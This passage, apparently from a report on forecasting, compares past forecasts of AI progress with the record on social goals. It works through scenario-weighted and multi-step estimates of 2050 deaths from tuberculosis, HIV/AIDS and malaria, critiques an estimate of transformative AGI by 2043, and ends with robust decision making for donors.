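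On average the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the past average or the latest trend would continue. They were also no better than the combined guesses of about 800 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the topic, used simple models and relied on past data.

The study covered only one year, during the pandemic, so it can't show how well anyone would forecast 2050. But it supports starting from the trend when forecasting life satisfaction, as most of the LEAP panel seem to have done.

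### How forecasts about AI have fared

Forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress several times. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores for the following summer. The forecasters expected the best AI system to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and it scored 50%. But they slightly overestimated progress in making image recognition hard to fool.

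The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a broader test. In the summer and autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about threats to humanity and shorter-term questions that researchers could score within a few years. The table shows the average probability each group gave to AI doing as well as it did by mid-2025.

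| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvements in language models produced all four results in the table, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The surprise was in the same direction as Steinhardt's result for mathematics.

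In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the forecast. Murphy and colleagues reported that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem surprisingly soon, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed ten weeks later.

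### What one early event can show

The event happened, so the 60% forecast was on the correct side of 50%. Its Brier score is 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Experts who gave 81% score 0.04, and those who gave 30% score 0.49.

The solution came surprisingly early. A constant chance of about 6% a year gives a 60% chance over 15 years, because 1 − 0.94¹⁵ is about 0.6. On that assumption, the chance of a solution by September 2026 was about 7%. It was even lower if the experts expected most of the chance to come in the 2030s, as AI improved. This is a reason to suspect that they were too cautious, but forecasters who answer dozens of questions should expect to see a few events that had only a 7% chance.

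The second solution adds some evidence. At the same constant rate, the chance of two solutions by late November 2026 would be about 1 in 300 if they were independent. But models and methods good enough for one famous problem are more likely to be good enough for another, so the true probability was higher.

A pattern of early events would be more informative, if researchers count the events properly. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only as a yes, since a no has to wait until the deadline. Scoring only the questions that have resolved early therefore makes even perfectly calibrated forecasters look too cautious. For example, if a panel gives 60% to each of 100 such questions and the annual chance stays constant over 15 years, about six should resolve as yes in the first year. Scoring only those six would make 60% look too low. If 20 resolve that year,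 the panel probably underestimated the pace of progress.

Even if 20 events happened earlier than forecast, they could share one cause if the questions were all about mathematics and coding. The evidence for a general bias would be stronger if events in separate fields, such as robotics and drug trials, also happened early.

### Early capabilities and late goals

Recent AI results have mostly come sooner than forecasters expected, while governments have met most of their social goals late or not at all. The evidence only partly supports moving forecasts of AI's abilities earlier and forecasts of its benefits later.

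The biggest problem with comparing the two records is that the AI results were tests of forecasts, while the social goals were targets. Governments often set ambitious targets to raise money or encourage effort, without believing that they are the most likely outcome. A missed polio target therefore doesn't show that someone who forecast its probability would have been wrong.

Forecasts about human welfare have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* was too pessimistic when it predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Demographers repeatedly proposed limits to life expectancy that countries then exceeded, and energy modellers greatly overestimated the future cost of solar power.

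AI has also sometimes progressed more slowly than forecast. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Kurzweil expected self-driving cars to be common by about 2010. Forecasts that underestimated AI progress date mainly from the 2020s, so they may reflect one unusually fast period. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post giving one person's impression of many old predictions, suggests that futurists are good at seeing what will become possible but expect it too soon. However, Fye and colleagues found that timing errors were balanced between too early and too late, which counts against this view.

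A narrower version of the contrast has better support because it compares forecasts that the same people made at the same time. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with clean electricity to become cheap sooner than it did, and machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they were. Progress on the climate questions required building expensive plants, whereas a company could test AI software in an afternoon. Albright's results fit this pattern, since computing was the only field in which most of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts came true on time.

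People don't always adopt AI as soon as it becomes capable. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton argued that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. The job includes more than reading scans, and someone has to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

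So a forecaster has good reason to allow for results coming sooner on tasks that a computer can do and check. The evidence is also a reason not to bring the dates for later steps forward by the same amount, but it doesn't justify adding a fixed delay to every social goal.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI might also improve forecasts directly. Early claims that language models could match superforecasters were unreliable, as Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. Some studies used too few questions. In others, the training data already contained the answers, or the models' news searches returned articles written after the event.

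ForecastBench, a test that Karger and other researchers introduced in 2024, avoids this by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. In its first results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's combined forecasts and 0.122 for the best AI model. By October 2025, on an updated version of the test that adjusts for question difficulty, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend and estimated that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a lot since then, so the best may well have caught up already.

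That would be very useful for questions about the next few months, such as whether a drug trial will succeed, but much less useful for questions about 2050. Suppose one forecaster expects death rates to keep falling by 1.1% a year, and another expects AI to triple that pace from 2035. Their forecasts for 2050 are far apart but are identical until 2035, so scoring them before then cannot show which forecaster is right.

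Good short-term forecasters may be better than average at long-range forecasts too, since they tend to be careful with evidence and base rates. Rethink Priorities treats this as a sensible starting assumption that needs testing. The 2022 tournament gives it little support so far, because people who did well and people who did badly on the short-term questions held similar ranges of views about the risk of human extinction by 2100.

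Researchers can't fairly test today's models on old forecasting questions, such as those from 1988, because the training data covers what happened later, including Pakistan's nuclear tests. They could instead train a model only on text from before 2000 and test its forecasts for 2025. Accurate forecasts would be the first real evidence that an AI system can forecast 25 years ahead. A poor result might not apply to current models, which are trained on far more text.

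## Combining the parts into one forecast

Scenarios, trends and trial timetables each describe only part of the progress toward a goal, so a forecaster has to combine them. Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 make a good worked example, because experts have already forecast them and there is a long record of earlier deaths.

### Weighting the scenarios

The simplest method is to multiply each scenario's forecast by the chance of that scenario and add up the results. Two of the numbers in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and the other inputs are assumptions.

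| AI progress by 2030 | Chance | Deaths in 2050 | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% (assumed) | 1.65 million (median expert) | 0.66 million |
| Moderate | 40% (assumed) | 1.1 million (assumed) | 0.44 million |
| Rapid | 20% (assumed) | 0.5 million (median expert) | 0.10 million |
| Total | 100% | | 1.20 million |

Other reasonable weights give similar answers. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave the three scenarios average chances of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, which gives a total of 1.23 million. Someone who thinks the mathematics of 2026 makes rapid progress much more likely might use 15%, 35% and 50%, which gives 0.88 million. If the assumed figure for moderate progress is wrong by 0.3 million, the total changes by only 0.12 million.

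This calculation is inexact because the forecasts are medians, not means. Deaths can't fall below zero, but they could be very high if drug resistance spreads or aid collapses, so the mean in each scenario is probably above the median. To allow for this, the forecaster has to say how uncertain each scenario's figure is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the true number is between half and twice the scenario's median, and that the logarithm of deaths follows a bell curve. A computer can then pick a scenario at random according to the weights, pick a number of deaths from that scenario's curve, and repeat this 100,000 times.

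The simulated futures have a median of about 1.15 million deaths and a mean of 1.39 million. The middle 80% run from 0.44 million to 2.6 million. Deaths from these diseases in 2050 are higher than in 2025 in about 14% of the futures and below 500,000 in about 13%.

The width of that range depends on the assumed spread within each scenario. The chance of fewer than 500,000 deaths depends less on it, and would still be 10% if the 80% range in each scenario ran only from two thirds of the median to one and a half times the median. Most of that chance comes from the rapid scenario, where the median is 500,000 deaths and so half of the futures fall below that number.

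A forecast's range should include disagreement between forecasters as well as each forecaster's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast growth in the late 2020s if AI progresses rapidly. Their median low estimate was 1.2% and their median high estimate was 5.5%. When the researchers pooled every economist's full range of answers, the high end rose to 6.4%.

### Checking the result against the trend

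Deaths would have to fall by about 6% a year from 2023 to match the rapid forecast, but by only 1.5% a year to match the slow one. The three diseases killed roughly 5 million people a year in the early 2000s, and the total has since fallen by about 3% a year, though the rate has differed by disease. The starting figure for tuberculosis comes from Asterisk's *Forecast*, and the other two are UNAIDS and WHO estimates.

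| Disease | Deaths then | Deaths in 2025 | Average yearly fall | Deaths in 2050 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 2.6 million (2001) | 1.13 million | 3.4% | 0.47 million |
| HIV/AIDS | 2.1 million (2004, the peak) | 0.57 million | 6.0% | 0.12 million |
| Malaria | 0.86 million (2000) | 0.63 million | 1.2% | 0.47 million |

These trends lead to about 1.06 million deaths in 2050, close to the figure assumed for moderate AI progress. The median expert therefore expects deaths to fall half as fast as in the past if AI progress is slow and twice as fast if it is rapid.

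The table also shows that the total depends heavily on malaria. If nobody died of tuberculosis in 2050 and deaths from the other two diseases followed their trends, the total would still be almost 590,000.

The trend for tuberculosis is not guaranteed to last either. Deaths fell by 35% between 2015 and 2025, but the rate of new cases fell by only 14%, according to *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降* (王, 2026). Most of the fall in deaths came from keeping patients alive. Treatment already works for most people who get it, so deaths will be hard to cut much further unless fewer people fall ill.

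### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also estimate the chance of fewer than 500,000 deaths by multiplying the probabilities of the four steps from AI capability to better lives. Each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps succeeded, because their success can change the chance of the later ones. For example, a new vaccine is more likely to reach most people if it works extremely well.

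All the inputs in this table are judgements. The last two columns show how the overall chance changes when one step changes and the others keep their central values.

| Step | Central estimate | Plausible range | Overall chance across that range | Overall chance if the step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most of the thinking in drug and vaccine research by 2035 | 80% | 60–95% | 6–9.5% | 10% |
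| Researchers have highly effective new tools against both tuberculosis and malaria by 2040 | 50% | 30–70% | 5–11% | 16% |
| Most people who need the tools get them by the late 2040s | 40% | 15–70% | 3–14% | 20% |
| Deaths fall below 500,000 in 2050 | 50% | 30–70% | 5–11% | 16% |

Multiplying the central estimates gives 8%. Use at scale affects the forecast most because it is the least likely step and has the widest range. If we were certain of AI's abilities, the forecast would rise by only two percentage points.

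The last step is uncertain because even good tools may not save enough lives. Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Forecasting global demand for novel TB vaccines* (2025) cites WHO modelling that a vaccine protecting half of the adolescents and adults who receive it could prevent up to 8.5 million deaths by 2050. Even the upper figure averages only about 340,000 deaths prevented a year over 25 years.

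The product leaves out every other way of reaching the goal. Donors might pay to deliver today's drugs to everyone, or researchers might invent the new tools with little help from AI. If these routes have a 6% chance of success whenever the main one fails, the total rises from 8% to 13.5%. The simulation gave nearly the same answer, but this is weak confirmation because both rest on guesses.

### The 2043 estimate

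Small errors matter much more in a longer chain. A well-known example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which divides the arrival of transformative AGI by 2043 into ten steps. The paper defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
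| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make enough of them | 60% |
| They greatly expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI don't delay it past 2043 | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
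| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, the same as if each of the ten steps had a probability of 58%. None of the steps looks hopeless. But ten steps at 80% would give 11%, and ten at 90% would give 35%, so a forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic at every step will end up with a final forecast that is far too pessimistic.

Critics said *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* committed the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages. One commenter objected that the steps are correlated, since cheaper AI and mass production of chips tend to occur together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed but said they had allowed for this. Their 46% estimate for chips and power assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and would otherwise have been much lower.

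Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection that using conditional probabilities doesn't resolve. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above its average by requiring all five to be above their own averages. This gives 1 in 32, but the true chance is 1 in 2, because a high number can make up for a low one. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, and clever AI could make up for clumsy robots. He also argued that a war would usually delay AGI rather than prevent it, so forecasters should add it to the other delays.

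Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had estimated only the chance of a delay beyond 2043, and that most wars wouldn't cause one. They added that AGI, if it came at all, would probably come near the deadline, so even a short delay could push it past 2043. This is a fair defence of the last five steps if AGI would come that late, but it doesn't show that every technical threshold is necessary. They thought their main disagreement with Christiano was about how much AI would speed up its own development.

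As of late 2026, several of the technical estimates look too low. The 16% estimate for running costs relied partly on estimates of how much computing the brain does. Christiano pointed out that, by this reasoning, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet machines already matched people on many visual tasks. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes question makes the 16% estimate even harder to defend, at least for mental work.

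The evidence on learning is more mixed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that AI can learn quickly when a computer can simulate the task and score the result, as in the board game Go, but that driving can't be perfectly simulated or scored. Mathematics is like Go in this way, so the proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence about tasks such as teaching children to swim. They also noted that companies rarely hire people to operate robots remotely, even though plenty of people would do it for $1 an hour, which suggests that the robots' bodies are also a problem.

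Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel allow a rough update of the total. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, counting only non-physical work. If AGI comes by then, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Drawing a straight line between those dates and multiplying by the 80% gives about 27% by 2043. Multiplying that by the original 60% for robots and 46% for chips and power gives 7.5%, almost 20 times the 2023 estimate.

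Even that may be too low, because the panel answered before AI settled the Navier–Stokes question. During the survey, the AI evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take experts about three hours. The median expert had expected a record of 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

### Adding setbacks without counting them twice

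The updated figure leaves out the five steps about regulation, war and other delays, which together would cut it by 62%. Panelists who forecast when AGI will arrive have presumably already considered such delays. The forecast of disease deaths also needs to avoid double-counting the effects of war, misuse of AI, loss of control over it, and a deliberate slowdown.

A slowdown before 2030 changes which AI scenario happens, so it belongs in the scenario weights. If a forecaster thinks governments are likely to slow AI down and moves ten percentage points from the rapid scenario to the moderate one, the chance of fewer than 500,000 deaths in the simulation falls from 13% to 9%. Multiplying the 9% by the chance of no slowdown would count the slowdown twice. A slowdown after 2030 can't change the weights, so it has to go into the forecasts within each scenario.

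In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction wouldn't necessarily slow progress, because vaccine researchers, for example, might still get access to a system that the public can't use.

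War could affect several steps at once by delaying AI, closing clinics and diverting aid. A forecaster who lowers the probability of each of the four steps by a tenth because of the same possible war cuts the product of the four by 34%. But a war with a 10% chance of happening can lower the overall chance of success by at most a tenth, even if it would make success impossible. A better method is to make one forecast with the war and one without it, then average them, weighted by the chance of war.

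The panel's median expert also gave a 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. The survey defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, so the figure covers both misuse and loss of control at that scale. If the forecasts of disease deaths left out this risk, including it would lower the chance of success by less than one percentage point; otherwise, no adjustment is needed.

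Estimates of different risks can overlap too. For this century, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid, and the chance of one from any cause at 15%. Adding them would count the AI risk twice, because the 15% already includes it.

The risk of catastrophe barely affects this forecast, but it matters a great deal to whether rapid progress is worth having. With 8 billion people alive, an extra 4% chance of losing a tenth of them amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths. If the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts widens steadily to 1.15 million deaths a year by 2050, rapid progress prevents about 14 million deaths from the three diseases by then. The expected deaths from catastrophe may therefore exceed the deaths prevented, though this comparison leaves out every other benefit of AI, and estimates of such rare events are very unreliable.

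A catastrophe could even make the forecast come true, because deaths from malaria might fall below the threshold if far fewer people were alive or if nobody was counting the deaths. The wording of the question should therefore make clear that such an outcome counts as a failure.

### Early signs with dates

A forecast for 2050 is more useful if the forecaster writes down in advance which events would change it. Sarma and colleagues recommend such triggers for governments preparing for AGI, for example AI completing several-week software projects without help. For the three diseases, many of the best signs come from Metaculus' forecasts about disease prevention, which also cover M72, a tuberculosis vaccine now in a trial with 20,000 people.

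| Date | Sign | Forecast or benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | M72's trial ends | 45% protection, with an 18% chance that the result is compatible with no effect |
| End of 2030 | The panel judges which AI scenario came about | 20% for rapid progress (assumed above) |
| February 2032 | A major regulator licenses M72 | A 28% chance that this hasn't happened by the end of 2039 |
| 2035 | Deaths from the three diseases | 1.7 million on the past trend of 3% a year, 1.3 million on a steady path to 500,000 |
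| April 2036 | First release of gene-drive mosquitoes | Could slip past 2040 |
| 2040 | People vaccinated with M72 | 168 million, with a 34% chance of fewer than 200,000 |

An expected success should change a forecast less than a surprising failure. Suppose M72 has an 82% chance of showing some protection. A clear success would be encouraging for later vaccines, and might raise the chance of highly effective new tools from 50% to 54%. For the forecast to be consistent, a failure would then have to lower that chance to about 32%. The product of the four steps would rise from 8% to 8.6% after a success and fall to 5.1% after a failure.

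News about supply could matter more. M72 contains an ingredient that its developer, GSK, also uses in a shingles vaccine with sales of $4 billion a year. GSK has declined to spend the roughly $200 million needed to make enough of the ingredient for a tuberculosis vaccine, which would earn far less. Metaculus' forecasters consider this the main reason the vaccine might work but still reach almost nobody by 2040. A deal to supply the ingredient would be good evidence about the third step, which has the most room to improve.

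The 2050 target could still be met if the 2035 benchmark were missed. If deaths were still at 1.7 million that year, they would have to fall by about 8% a year to reach 500,000 by 2050. That is faster than they have fallen worldwide so far, but slower than American tuberculosis deaths fell after the first antibiotics.

### Choosing policies that work in many futures

A health minister has to set a budget before knowing what will happen by 2035. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, proposes a way to make such choices. Their approach, which became known as robust decision making, starts with possible policies instead of a single best forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test each policy in thousands of plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and redesign it. They repeat this until they have a policy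 that does reasonably well in almost all of those futures.

They often measure performance by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have. This example uses invented numbers for a donor with a fixed budget. Each cell shows lives saved by 2050, in millions, with regret in brackets.

| Future | All on delivery | All on research | Half on each, with a review in 2028 |
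|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 6 (0) | 1 (5) | 4 (2) |
| Rapid progress, good clinics | 7 (5) | 12 (0) | 10 (2) |
| Rapid progress, neglected clinics | 8 (0) | 3 (5) | 7 (1) |

The mixed policy isn't the best choice in any of these futures, but its regret is at most 2 million lives, compared with up to 5 million for each of the other policies. The review helps because the donor can move money towards delivery if M72 succeeds, or towards research if it fails.

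The best policy still depends on the probabilities. If the donor is confident that the three futures have chances of 60%, 20% and 20%, spending everything on delivery saves 6.6 million lives on average, compared with 5.8 million for the mixed policy. At 30%, 50% and 20%, the mixed policy does best, saving 7.6 million compared with 6.9 million for each of the other two policies. Robust decision making is most useful when the donor can't choose between such sets of odds, as with AI progress.

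The results also depend on which futures the analysts include. Research would do better in a future where AI makes a single-dose malaria vaccine so cheap that donors hardly need to fund delivery. Policies that poor countries can afford to run themselves would do better if donors abandoned health aid altogether. Analysts can ask people who disagree about AI to add the futures they consider most likely, and see whether the same policy still does well.
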